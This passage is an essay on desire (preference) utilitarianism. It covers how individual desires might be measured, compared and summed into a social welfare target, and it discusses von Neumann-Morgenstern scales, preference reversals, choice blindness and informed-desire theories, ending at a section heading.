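# Desire utilitarianism: from individual desires to a measure of social welfare

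## What desire utilitarianism says

Desire utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act, rule or policy is the one that produces the most desire satisfaction, added up over everyone it affects. Most philosophers call it preference utilitarianism. It belongs to the utilitarian tradition that Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill made famous, but desire utilitarians want people to get what they want as far as possible, whereas Bentham and Mill wanted the most happiness.

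The blogger Alonzo Fyfe used the name "desire utilitarianism" for a different theory, for instance in *Evaluating Moral Theories* (2007). That theory, since renamed desirism, evaluates desires by their tendency to fulfil or thwart other desires.

### A theory of what to maximise

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams divided utilitarianism into three claims in the introduction to their collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). Consequentialism is the claim that people should choose actions by the states of affairs that result from them. Welfarism is the claim that the value of a state of affairs depends only on the welfare of those in it. Sum-ranking is the claim that the better of two states of affairs is the one in which everybody's welfare adds up to a larger total.

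Welfare here means how well a person's life goes for that person. Many economists and philosophers call this "utility". The three claims leave open what welfare consists in, so a utilitarian still has to choose. Richard Brandt's "Two Concepts of Utility", an essay in Miller and Williams (1982), *The Limits of Utilitarianism*, describes two candidates, happiness and the satisfaction of desire. On Brandt's account of happiness, a person enjoys an experience when it makes them want to continue it for its own sake, and enjoys it more the stronger that want is. Brandt, a utilitarian, once defended the desire theory but later rejected it because desires change during a life.

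Happiness and the satisfaction of desire usually go together. People want enjoyment, they tend to want most the things they have enjoyed before, and someone who has looked forward to an opera for years is pleased to be there even if the performance is dull. But some desires have other sources. Brandt describes parents who pity the neighbours because their son has taken up motorcycle repair. Suppose a boy grows up hearing this, comes to want a respectable profession, and works hard to enter one, but finds little in it to enjoy, when motorcycle repair would have suited him very well. His life has gone worse than it might have on the happiness theory, but it may have gone better on the desire theory if he wanted the standing for its own sake and wanted it strongly enough.

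### Desire and its satisfaction

A desire is a state of wanting something to be the case. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nora desires tea. She will typically make herself a cup, feel an urge for it if she has to wait, find the thought of it pleasant, and keep coming back to it in her mind. Philosophers usually explain her desire as a disposition to act and feel in these ways, and she can have it while thinking about something else.

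In this theory, a desire is satisfied when the desired state of affairs comes about, whereas in ordinary speech satisfaction is a feeling. If a woman wants her friend in India to have received her letter, her desire is satisfied when the letter arrives, whether or not she ever hears of it. Brandt considered several ways to tighten this definition. If a man desires his wife's loyalty, she might add to his welfare by being loyal, by making sure he believes she is, or only by doing both. On the plain definition, her loyalty is enough. A theorist could also require that the man believe she is loyal, or take some pleasure in her loyalty, but each addition moves the theory back towards the happiness view it was meant to replace.

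Most desire theorists also count only intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake and not only as a means. In the 2016 handbook chapter *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, the philosopher Chris Heathwood describes a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. It snows, but she has had to cancel the trip, so the snow does her no good. Without the restriction, one goal would also count several times, once for itself and again for each step toward it. But the restriction may exclude too much. A father who wants to see top marks on his son's report card seems to benefit when he sees them, even though he may want them only for what they will lead to.

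### How desire took the place of happiness

The idea that living well means getting what one wants is old, but ancient and medieval philosophers mostly raised it to reject it. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates' opponent Callicles defends it. Historians of the theory often trace its more favorable reception to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "whatsoever is the object of any man's appetite or desire" is what that man calls good. This is at least as much a remark about the word "good" as a theory of welfare. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick read it as a theory of welfare, and his reply may be the first thorough discussion of the desire theory.

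Sidgwick thought that a person's good could not be defined by actual desires, since people often want things that disappoint them. If "good" has to do with desire at all, he wrote in the *Methods of Ethics*, it must mean what a person would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what having it would be like. This is the informed version of the theory. Sidgwick did not accept it in the end, but John Rawls drew on it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) for his account of a person's good.

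The theory became most established in economics, where desire was brought in as a sign of satisfaction. Arthur Pigou, one of the founders of welfare economics, held in 1920 that welfare consists of states of consciousness, much as Bentham had. But he wanted something he could measure, and money measures those states only indirectly, through how much a person wants a thing, as shown by what they will pay for it. Desire therefore served as a sign of the feeling of satisfaction. In his 1951 article *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, Pigou still warned that this sign is imperfect, because people make mistakes about what will please them and their satisfaction is not always proportional to the intensity of their desire. He complained that some economists used the word "utility" for both desire and satisfaction.

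His successors in welfare economics mostly dropped the feeling. According to Heathwood, they came to treat preference satisfaction as welfare itself rather than as evidence of it. (A preference ranks one thing above another, whereas a desire has a single object.) Decision theory encouraged the same change. Frank Ramsey, whose essay "Truth and Probability" (1926) is one of its founding works, stipulated that "goods" would mean the things a person ultimately desires.

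The economist John Harsanyi then made this usage into a moral theory. In an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, he defined social utility in terms of people's own preferences and called the result preference utilitarianism. He also proved theorems meant to show that an impartial judge must add these preferences up. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare reached a similar conclusion from the logic of moral language. He held that to make a moral judgement is to prescribe for every situation exactly like this one, whichever role in it one might occupy. The judge must therefore imagine being each of the people affected, with that person's desires rather than the judge's own. Anyone who does this will give equal weight to equal interests, so equal benefits will count equally, whoever receives them. Hare argued that this amounts to maximising total benefit. Peter Singer, who drew heavily on Hare,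 defended a preference view in 1979 but has since adopted a form of utilitarianism based on happiness.

Harsanyi and Hare meant slightly different things by utility. Sen and Williams point out that Hare's notion is the fulfilment of desire, while Harsanyi's is based on choice, with numbers derived from what people choose when outcomes are uncertain. An observer can record a choice, but the desire behind it is a state of the person and may be only one of several influences on that choice.

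### Why people hold the view

Much of the appeal of desire utilitarianism comes from the simple thought that it must be sensible to bring about what people want. Harsanyi expressed this thought as the principle of preference autonomy, on which an individual's own wants and preferences are the only ultimate criterion of what is good or bad for that individual. He allowed that people can want things that are bad for them, but he could make sense of this only as a conflict between such a want and what the same person prefers at some deeper level. Peter Railton held a related view, that what is good for a person must connect with something the person would find at least somewhat compelling if rational and aware. It is hard to believe that people benefit from something that does not appeal to them and never will.

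However, respect for people's judgement gives desire utilitarianism less support than it seems to. Sen and Williams object that valuing autonomy means valuing people's capability to choose, which differs from valuing whatever they choose. They are right, because a sufficiently well-informed planner could satisfy a great many desires while leaving people no decisions to make. They also think that the theory gets the order of explanation backwards. Someone who asks what to choose can sensibly be told "whatever is most valuable", but "whatever I would choose" is a poor answer to the question of what is valuable. A desire utilitarian can reply that things have no value for a person apart from that person's attitudes, so the choice has no independent value to track. The disagreement is then fundamental, and neither side has an argument that ought to persuade the other. It does not undermine Harsanyi's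 more modest point that nobody else's tastes should settle what is good for me.

Economists also had a practical motive, since they can observe what people buy and at what price, but not the pleasure people feel. Purchases and other choices show only preferences, though, and the utilitarian sum requires more than those. In *Desire, preference, and utilitarianism*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) argues that it requires the mental intensity of a desire, which behaviour does not reveal and which may have no numerical measure. If he is right, the desire theory has lost much of its practical advantage over the happiness theory.

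Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974, is probably the argument that has done most to turn philosophers away from happiness as the measure of welfare. Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while the person floated in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain. If only pleasant experience matters, everyone should plug in for life, but most people who consider the offer don't want to. The desire theory can explain why refusing might be sensible, because people want to actually write the novel and have the friend, and the machine would leave those desires unsatisfied however convincing the illusion. Harsanyi made the same point with the example of giving a friend a present, where the giver's main aim is the friend's pleasure and not their own. One awkward implication is that a person who wanted only pleasant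 experiences would do well to plug in on either theory, though many people would accept that.

On other theories, some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Heathwood notes that nearly everybody wants these things, so the desire theory can explain why they look like universal goods. The two views differ only over the rare person who has no interest in them, and it is not obvious that such a person would benefit from forced friendship.

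### The sum and what it assumes

To guide a society these ideas have to yield a social welfare target: a single quantity, built from individual desires, for a society or planner to maximise. The natural way to build it begins with one person. Give each of that person's intrinsic desires a number for its strength. Add the strengths of the satisfied desires and subtract the strengths of the frustrated ones. Then add the results for everyone:

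**W = Σᵢ (Sᵢ − Fᵢ)**

Here Sᵢ is the total strength of person *i*'s satisfied desires, Fᵢ is the total strength of that person's frustrated desires, and W is the target. Most desire theorists agree that satisfying a stronger desire does a person more good. They agree less on whether it matters how long the person has had the desire. Some would not add up desires within a life, and would instead ask which whole life the person most wants to lead.

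The formula makes sense only if desires are real states with strengths, because it uses those strengths as inputs. Pruss has an example with one brownie and one serving of ice cream to share between two people who both prefer the brownie. That shared preference isn't enough to determine which allocation is better, so the strengths are needed. Suppose Ann's desires have strengths of 9 for the brownie and 2 for the ice cream, and Ben's have strengths of 5 and 4. If Ann gets the brownie, her balance is 9 − 2 = 7 and Ben's is 4 − 5 = −1, so W = 6. If Ben gets it, W = −6.

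Desires must also belong to separate individuals, so that each one counts towards the welfare of the person who has it and of nobody else. This is a more questionable requirement than it sounds, because many desires are about other people. The separation between individuals is also lost once their welfare is added up. Sen and Williams complain that persons then matter no more individually than petrol tanks do in a study of national petrol consumption.

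Finally, desires must be quantities that can be added, which requires a common unit and, for some purposes, a zero. If we multiply both of Ben's numbers by ten, he still prefers the brownie and makes the same choices, even between gambles, but W is now higher if he gets it. So somebody has to set how Ben's unit compares with Ann's, since it can't be worked out from Ben's preferences. The zero matters when the population can change. Pruss observes that adding a fixed amount to all of a person's utilities leaves their preferences unchanged but can turn their life's balance from negative to positive, which on the total view makes creating that person good rather than bad.

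A measure of social welfare therefore has to be built from desires in a particular order. The first steps are to measure a desire and to decide whether mistaken desires and desires about other people count. The next step is to combine a person's desires over a life in which they change, sometimes because of policy. Desires then have to be compared between people, and adding them has to be justified. The last steps are to find a proxy for the total in economic and policy data, and then to ask whether the total should be a society's target.

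## Desires as states that can be measured

Desire utilitarians need a number for the strength of each desire, and what that number measures depends on what a desire is. In his essay in Miller and Williams, Brandt explained a desire as a bundle of dispositions, rather than an event people can observe in themselves, like an itch. Take a woman who wants her daughter to win a scholarship. She tends more to do things that she thinks will make a win likelier. She also tends to be pleased if she hears that her daughter has won when she expected bad news, and disappointed if she hears that her daughter has lost when she expected a win. She wants the scholarship more than a new car if, other things being equal, these tendencies are stronger for the scholarship. An aversion consists of the opposite tendencies.

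On this account, a person can have many desires at once, and some can be about the past. Brandt's example is wanting to have spoken more diplomatically yesterday, which counts as a desire because he would do something about it if he could. The account also implies that a desire can fail without hurting the person. People feel disappointed only when they think about the matter, so how frustrated they feel is a poor guide to how many of their desires have failed.

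### Rival accounts of desire

Many philosophers pick out one member of Brandt's bundle and treat the rest as side effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. The theory mentions belief because people can be disposed to do things they don't want to do, as a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter. Dennis Stampe found a counterexample even to this version. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault may serve that way because of the belief, without wanting to double fault. The theory also has trouble with desires that leave a person nothing to do, such as wanting a committee to decide in one's favour regardless of how one acts.

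Other philosophers explain desire through feeling. Galen Strawson argued that creatures who could feel pleasure but couldn't act would still seem to want the things that pleased them. Critics reply that pleasure is normally an effect of getting, or seeming to get, what one wants, and an effect can't be the same thing as its cause. On a third view, which may go back to Socrates, to want something is to judge it good, or at least for it to appear good. This fits people who deliberate, but rats, which presumably have no idea of the good, also seem to want to get away from cats. Timothy Schroeder drew on neuroscience to identify desires with the brain's system of reward-based learning, which normally causes the actions and feelings we associate with wanting but might in principle exist without them.

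Economists largely set aside desire as an inner state and worked from the preferences shown in people's choices. But Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, warned that people's choices don't always reflect what they really prefer. A record of choices also leaves out desires that people never had the chance to act on, or simply didn't, as when someone craves a mango all evening but doesn't go out to buy one.

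Brandt's view is closer to what philosophers call holistic theories, on which a person has a desire if enough of the typical signs are present. These theories have an advantage in accounting for a desire's strength. A parent who is sleepy or in a low mood may be slower to act for a child's benefit, and may feel worse at the thought of a dog bite than at the thought of chicken pox even if the two would do about equal harm. The parent's desire for the child's welfare does not seem to rise and fall with these reactions. A theory that identifies the desire with one reaction has difficulty accounting for this, while a holistic theorist can treat a single weak sign as a quirk. But a holistic theorist has to decide what to do when the signs conflict.

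### What makes one desire stronger than another

Harsanyi's example of such a disagreement is Jack, a heavy smoker who decides after much soul-searching that the pleasure of smoking isn't worth the risk to his health, but still lights up nearly every time he feels the urge. Jack has a desire to quit and a desire to go on smoking. If we call one of them stronger, we might mean that he feels it more intensely, that he would prefer to have it satisfied if he had to choose, or that it is more effective, so that he acts on it when the two conflict.

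Jack's desire to smoke is more effective than his desire to quit, and it may well feel more intense. But he says he would much rather quit, and he has sought medical help, which Harsanyi takes as a sign that he means it. Suppose a theorist defines preference in terms of desire and says that Jack prefers quitting because his desire to quit is stronger. That is true only if "stronger" refers to the desire he would prefer to have satisfied. To identify that desire, we have to find out what Jack prefers, so the definition is circular.

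Harsanyi concluded that desires by themselves give no well-defined utility. He thought we can learn what a person is drawn to from their desires, but we need their preferences to learn their priorities. He could, however, define desire in terms of preference, since desiring something can be defined as preferring to have it rather than not. He also suggested that philosophers who write of a "desire theory" of utility, such as Brandt, should call it a preference theory.

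Harsanyi has shown only that for welfare we want the desire a person would prefer to have satisfied, and that this is already a preference. Felt intensity and effectiveness can both be defined without mentioning preference, so a utility based on either would be well defined, but it would be a bad measure of how Jack's life is going. If we went by effectiveness, we would have to say that each cigarette does him more good than abstaining would, merely because he gave in. If we went by felt intensity, we would give almost no weight to desires that people rarely feel, such as the wish for a friend in India to have received a letter.

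Brandt can partly reply that acting on an urge is only one of the dispositions in his bundle. Jack would presumably be delighted to learn that he had given up for good, he may be disappointed with himself each time he fails, and he sees a doctor. On Brandt's view these are also part of wanting to quit, so Jack's preference isn't a further fact beyond his dispositions. But Brandt gives no rule for weighing a visit to the doctor against a cigarette. Without such a rule, his account ranks two desires only when most of the dispositions support the same ranking.

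Harsanyi's notion of preference has a similar gap. He says that both choices and verbal statements indicate what a person actually prefers, and in Jack's case the two conflict. Harsanyi goes with the statement because Jack has thought carefully and sought help. A smoker who talks like Jack but never does anything about it is a harder case. "Prefers" is therefore ambiguous in much the same way as "desires more strongly", and a theorist who switches from desires to preferences still has to decide which of a person's conflicting tendencies to count. The real advantage of preferences is that they are comparisons, and a theorist can derive numbers from enough comparisons.

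### How to build a scale

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the standard method in 1944. It uses choices between gambles. Suppose a woman would like a concert ticket best, a book next, and nothing least. Give the concert the number 1 and nothing the number 0. Then offer her the book for certain or a gamble that gives her some chance of the concert and otherwise nothing. If the chance is 95% she will probably take the gamble, and if it is 5% she will take the book. Somewhere in between she is indifferent. Suppose that this happens at 60%. The value of a gamble on this scale is the average of the values of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the book must have the same value as the gamble:

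**u(book) = 0.6 × u(concert) + 0.4 × u(nothing) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6**

The same method can assign values to things outside the original range. If she is indifferent between the concert for certain and a 25% chance of a weekend in Paris, then a quarter of the weekend's value equals 1, so the weekend has a value of 4. If she is indifferent between nothing and a gamble with a 20% chance of the concert and an 80% chance of a parking fine, then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × u(fine) = 0, so the fine has a value of −0.25.

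The method depends on several assumptions about her preferences. She must be able to compare any two options. If she prefers the concert to the book and the book to nothing, she must prefer the concert to nothing. There must also be some probability at which she is indifferent between getting the book for certain and a gamble between the concert and nothing, so nothing can be infinitely better than anything else. And if she prefers the concert to the book, she must prefer a 10% chance of the concert to a 10% chance of the book when the other 90% is the same in both gambles. If her preferences meet these conditions, one set of numbers will fit all her choices between gambles.

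Infinitely many sets of numbers will fit, but they differ only in where the zero is and how large the unit is. We could have given the concert 100 and getting nothing 20. The book would then get 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68, and she would make the same choices. This is what Brandt meant when he wrote that the number for a desire is unique only "up to a linear transformation". Temperature scales have the same feature, which is why 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10.

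Suppose we take the strength of a desire to be the difference between having the thing and not having it, in line with Harsanyi's definition of desire. On the first scale, the strengths are 0.6 and 1. On the second, they are 68 − 20 = 48 and 100 − 20 = 80. On both scales she wants the book 60% as much as the concert, not 68% as much as the raw values of 68 and 100 might suggest, because subtracting removes the arbitrary zero. The unit is still arbitrary, but that causes no trouble as long as we are dealing with one person.

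The 60% may reflect how she feels about risk as well as how much she wants the book, so it is disputable whether the scale measures welfare. The scale also gives numbers to outcomes, and these numbers can't always be divided among separate desires. Brandt observed that someone who has just eaten a steak no longer wants another and is likely to want fish or peanuts less too. A dinner of steak and fish may therefore be worth less to that person than the sum of what each is worth alone.

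We can test whether the strengths of the woman's desires can be added by asking which of two gambles she prefers. The first gives her an even chance of getting both the book and the concert or neither. The second gives her an even chance of getting just the book or just the concert. If she is indifferent, the two together are worth 1.6. If she isn't, adding the strengths of her satisfied desires will give the wrong total, and we have to value the combination as a whole.

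### How many desires a person has

A list of desires can also go wrong by including the same want more than once. In a note to his essay, Brandt asks us to compare two acts. One leads to W, X, Y and finally Z. The person wants Z for itself and the other three only as steps toward it. The other act leads directly to U, which the person wants for itself and wants more than Z. The act that leads to U is better. But suppose U has a strength of 10, Z has 8, and each of the three steps has 4. If we count everything the person wants, the longer route scores 20 and U scores only 10, so a desire would gain weight simply by being hard to satisfy.

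Counting only intrinsic desires deals with this example, but not every duplicate is a means to something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who wants to shout at a drunken reveler in the street but also wants to be civil, and so wants not to shout. Keeping quiet is an instance of being civil rather than a step toward it, so excluding only means would still count one want twice. Instrumental desires can also become partly intrinsic. Harsanyi's example is an engineering student who takes up mathematics because engineers need it and comes to enjoy it for itself. Only part of the student's desire now counts, and it is hard to know how large that part is.

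Parts and wholes raise a similar problem. A man who wants a week in Rome may also want to see the Forum, eat well and be somewhere warm. We could describe him as having one desire or four, and his behaviour would fit either description. If we gave each desire we listed its own number, he could raise his total score by describing his holiday in more detail.

The best way to avoid this is to assign numbers to whole outcomes rather than to individual desires. We ask how much he prefers the week in Rome, with everything it includes, to staying at home, and the answer doesn't depend on how many wants we list. This is a better reason for starting from preferences than Harsanyi's argument about circularity. But we can then no longer think of a person's welfare as a collection of separate satisfactions, which was part of what made the theory easy to understand.

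Even a person's attitude to a whole outcome can depend on how it is described. The philosopher Frederic Schick, in an essay in Sen and Williams, argues that people value events only under some description. If you hold the last ticket sold in a lottery but don't know it was the last, you will be keen to win and indifferent to whether the last ticket is drawn, though these are the same event. It is then unclear which attitude should go into the sum. Bentham didn't have this problem because he summed pleasure, and an event gives the same pleasure however people describe it.

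Schick thinks the choice of description can affect policy. When artificial kidneys were scarce, Britain gave them to the patients most likely to benefit, while Italy treated patients first come, first served. People might favour the British policy if asked to value the two as ways of promoting recovery, and the Italian one if asked to value them by how equally they treat patients. Schick considers using the description that the decision-maker has in mind, but a decision-maker may have several in mind, or may not have foreseen the outcome. He also considers using whichever descriptions would produce the most utility, but to work that out we would have to describe the results of using them, and so would again have to choose a description.

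He concludes that modern utilitarians have no adequate answer. However, he also says that people can value two descriptions of one event differently only if they don't know that both describe the same event. Utilitarians could therefore reply that we should use the values people would have if they knew, which is already a step from actual desires toward informed ones. This reply works well for the lottery but is less satisfying for the kidneys, since people who know that a policy is both efficient and unequal may still answer according to whichever feature the question mentions.

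### Preferences that change with the question

Psychologists have found many cases in which the way they ask a question affects the answer. The best known are preference reversals, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. *Evaluation Scale or Output Format* explains the effect with two bets, one with a 28 in 36 chance of winning $10 and the other with a 3 in 36 chance of winning $100. On average the first pays about $7.78 and the second about $8.33. Most people choose the first when offered the pair, but most put a higher price on the second when asked to price each bet, so the two methods give inconsistent rankings.

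The effect is large. In *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, an eye-tracking experiment from 2012, people saw each pair of bets twice and chose the safer bet both times for 66% of the pairs, but they bid more for the riskier bet in 61% of the pairs. Reversals also occur when the options differ in delay rather than risk. *Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making* describes an experiment in which people chose a smaller, sooner reward over a larger, later one about 74% of the time, but bid more for the sooner reward only about 31% of the time.

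One possible explanation is that people see both bets when they choose but only one when they set a price, so they lose track of the comparison. López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024), in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, tested this with real money. Participants chose between the bets in three pairs and also valued each bet separately. One group of 101 did these tasks without a break. Another group of 93 had to stop partway through a pair to do sums, and a third group of 96 kept a written record of the bets and their own answers. If forgetting were the cause, the group with written records should have reversed least often and the interrupted group most often. But the interruption made no significant difference, and the group with written records reversed more often than the first group, choosing the safer bet but putting a higher value on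 the riskier one in 19% of cases.

O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that people with perfectly stable preferences still make errors, and may make more of them in one kind of task than in another. Suppose that everyone in a group prefers the safer bet. They might pick it 90% of the time when choosing, but price it higher only 60% of the time because pricing is harder. The two results would differ by 30 percentage points although nobody's preference had changed. Many psychologists infer from such differences that people had no settled preference and constructed one when asked, but this inference seems too quick.

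O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore worked out which combinations of results stable preferences could produce, and compared these with the results of 323 earlier experiments and 424 newer ones. In roughly 70 to 80% of the experiments, people looked more cautious when choosing than when valuing, as the older literature would predict. But in 80 to 90%, the results were statistically compatible with stable preferences plus noise.

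This doesn't establish that preferences are stable, because comparing group percentages is a weak test. The newer experiments recorded both choices and valuations from the same people, which allowed a stronger test. O'Donoghue and colleagues applied it to 84 groupings of the data and rejected stable preferences in about 80% of them. The stronger test assumes that preferences and errors follow a normal distribution, so some of the rejections may be due to that assumption. People were more cautious when choosing in about half of the groupings and more cautious when valuing in the other half, which makes the differences harder to correct for than a consistent bias would be.

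This matters for the von Neumann-Morgenstern scale in particular, because asking someone what chance of a concert would be exactly as good as a book is a valuation task of the kind these experiments study. A woman who answers 60% might still choose the book when she is offered either the book or a 70% chance of the concert. We would then have to decide whether the book is worth 0.6 or more than 0.7.

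### Choices that people don't recognise

More alarmingly, people seem to give reasons for choices they didn't make. In the original choice blindness experiment, participants looked at photographs of two faces and picked the more attractive one. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants reported the switch only 13% of the time, and otherwise they usually explained the choice as if it were their own. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a later version in Singapore, found a similar rate of 16.9%. It also found that people came to like the face they had been led to believe they chose, but this lasted only minutes and had gone when researchers retested them days or weeks later.

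Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same thing with written text. Fifty people read pairs of AI-written answers and picked the better one. Four times per person, the next page showed the rejected answer as the one they had picked, and they were asked to justify it. They reported only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 people reported none.

These figures are uncertain because people may notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* by measuring pupils, which widen when people are surprised. In their first experiment, 41 participants chose between photographs on a screen, and the researchers swapped eight of each participant's choices. Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps on the spot. The total rose to 92.1% after the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. Participants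 rarely picked out pairs that had not been swapped, so they weren't guessing. Their pupils also widened at swaps they had said nothing about. Ten participants had stayed silent throughout, and nine of them explained that they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

An earlier study of 87 adolescents, *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, had already found a gap of this sort. The adolescents reported about 10% of swaps at the time and more than half afterwards. Wu accepts that some of his participants may have noticed more than they reported, but argues that this does not matter for his purpose, because the companies that collect such judgements record only the answers. It matters a great deal here, because a person who knows what they chose and is too polite to complain still has the preference. Choice blindness is therefore much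 weaker evidence against stable preferences than it first appeared, and weaker than preference reversals.

### Why unstable answers need not mean absent desires

A realist about desires, who thinks they are real states of a person and not just summaries of behaviour, can accept most of these findings. The experiments test preferences about things that hardly anyone has a standing view on, such as the price of a 3 in 36 chance of $100. People want such a bet only for the money, or for what the money will buy, and have to work out on the spot what the bet is worth to them. They may well do this differently when they are choosing than when they are setting a price. It doesn't follow that they are making up their desire for money, or for the things they would spend it on. Most desire theorists also count only intrinsic desires, so they wouldn't count the desire for a bet.

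Realists can also point out that desires explain a lot even when nobody is asking about them. Suppose Nora notices a new tin of tea on her boyfriend's kitchen counter and is delighted that it is a kind she hasn't tried. The natural explanation is that she already wanted to try new teas, even though she wasn't thinking about tea when she walked in. If desires existed only while someone was asking about them, it would be hard to explain why she noticed the tin. Her desire could be stable even if she gave a different answer each time a researcher asked what she would pay for the tea.

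I find this convincing as a defence of the claim that desires exist, but it gives little support to the claim that they can be measured. The less directly people's answers reflect a desire, the harder it is to work out its strength from those answers. A desire could also be real without having an exact strength. Nora may want tea more than coffee even if there is no fact about whether she wants it 1.3 or 1.4 times as much.

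A utilitarian can tolerate some of this vagueness. In the earlier example of the brownie and the ice cream, Ann preferred the brownie by 7 and Ben by only 1. If each of the four desire strengths used to calculate those figures could be off by 1 in either direction, Ann's preference would still be at least 5 and Ben's at most 3, so Ann should get the brownie. If each could be off by 2, Ann's could be as low as 3 and Ben's as high as 5, and there would be no way to tell who should get it.

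## Mistaken desires and what an informed person would want

Even a perfect measure of what people want would be a poor guide to their welfare when their desires rest on a mistake. Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has severe pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron asks for medicine B because he believes it is the best, although it does nothing against his type of pneumonia. If we count his preference as it stands, we have to conclude that the useless medicine makes him better off. To avoid this result, many desire theorists count only the desires that people would have if they knew the facts.

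Ron's mistake is fairly easy to correct. He wants B only as a means to getting well, so a theorist who counts only intrinsic desires can ignore B and count his desire to recover. The von Neumann-Morgenstern scale gives the same result. If recovery is 1 and staying ill is 0 on Ron's scale, and he thinks B has a 90% chance of curing him, he values B at 0.9. If its real chance is zero, B is worth 0 on his scale. We correct the figure by changing the probability and leaving his desires alone.

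Other mistakes affect the desires themselves. Heathwood describes someone who craves a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants to eat the pie for its own sake, so restricting the theory to intrinsic desires doesn't exclude this one. People can also fail to want things they would like. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, supposes that he would love pineapple if he tasted it but has no desire to try any.

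### Adding the missing facts

Harsanyi therefore defined a person's utility by informed preferences, the preferences the person would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. An actual preference that conflicts with these is mistaken. He thought this definition was consistent with his principle of preference autonomy because it removes only people's errors of fact. Suppose Peter could become either a good mathematician or a good historian, and chooses history. An observer could rightly call this the wrong choice if Peter has misjudged his abilities, his job prospects, or how long his interest will last. But Harsanyi thought nobody could call it wrong on the grounds that mathematics is the more valuable subject, if Peter doesn't want to choose by that standard.

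The philosopher David Enoch has questioned whether a desire theorist is entitled to correct people's desires for missing information. People change a watch's battery because the watch may not show the correct time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be right and changing the battery would be pointless. Similarly, if wanting something is what makes it good for a person, there seems to be no separate fact about what is good for them that a better-informed desire could get right.

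Sobel replies that information shows people what an option would really be like. Someone who wants to find out which ice cream they like best will clean their palate between flavours, and won't start while they can still taste toothpaste. They want to react to the ice cream itself, even though they aren't looking for a flavour that is best whether or not they like it. This is a good answer to Enoch, but while it gives us a reason to inform people about their options, it gives us no obvious reason to change anything else about them.

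### Brandt's therapy

Brandt went further and specified how a person should test a desire against the facts. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he described "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Nobody may influence the result through prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or artificially induced relaxation. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this treatment and irrational if it would not. He proposed replacing the word "good" with "rationally desired", so that questions about what is good would become questions about psychology.

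The boy who wanted a respectable profession because his parents looked down on motorcycle repair might lose that desire if he repeatedly pictured the working day in each job. But Brandt accepted that people learn some desires so firmly in childhood that nothing will extinguish them, and that these are rational on his definition. The philosopher James Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, finds this unacceptable. An alcoholic may be fully aware that drinking has lost him his family, job and friends, and still want to drink as much as ever. Sennett suggests that if facts neither weaken nor strengthen a desire, we might call it neither rational nor irrational. That would be a more natural use of the words, but a utilitarian still wouldn't know whether to count the desire.

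Harsanyi made a similar objection. Suppose a drug addict concludes that he would be much better off without his habit, but cognitive psychotherapy doesn't reduce his craving. Harsanyi asks why the result of an arbitrary psychological procedure should matter more than the addict's own judgement. The addict could still try medication, hypnosis or another treatment. As with Jack the smoker, Harsanyi relies on what the addict has decided after careful thought, so the informed preference is to quit.

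Harsanyi makes Brandt's position sound worse than it is. He takes Brandt to mean that an addict whose craving survives the therapy need not worry about it any longer. But the addict's desires for health, work and a family life will presumably survive too, and a utilitarian can count all of these desires along with the craving and still find that the addict would be better off if he quit. However, the craving still counts at full strength, and if the addiction is bad enough, it might outweigh everything else.

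Adrian Piper objects more generally, in the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, that Brandt has separated psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational from irrational ones. Repeated exposure changes a desire by conditioning, much as it might cure a phobia, whereas deliberation changes it by giving the person a reason. Brandt says that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure "would actually diminish it". Piper answers that what would happen is still hypothetical, so the word "actually" adds nothing. This answer seems too quick, since it can be a fact that a glass would break if someone dropped it. But people have dropped many glasses, and hardly anyone has been through Brandt's therapy, so we know much less about what it would do.

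David Velleman, in "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988), doubted that there is a single fact about how the therapy would turn out. The same information can be represented in different ways, which can affect a person's desires differently. A smoker might learn about the risk of lung cancer from a percentage, a photograph of a diseased lung or an account of one patient's last months. All three could be accurate and vivid, yet the smoker might still want to smoke after seeing the percentage but not after seeing the photograph. If no one way of representing the facts is the right one, "rationally desired" has no definite meaning in such cases. The reply to Schick's lottery example doesn't work here, because a smoker can know that the photograph and the percentage concern the same risk and still react to them differently.

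### Advice to an uninformed self

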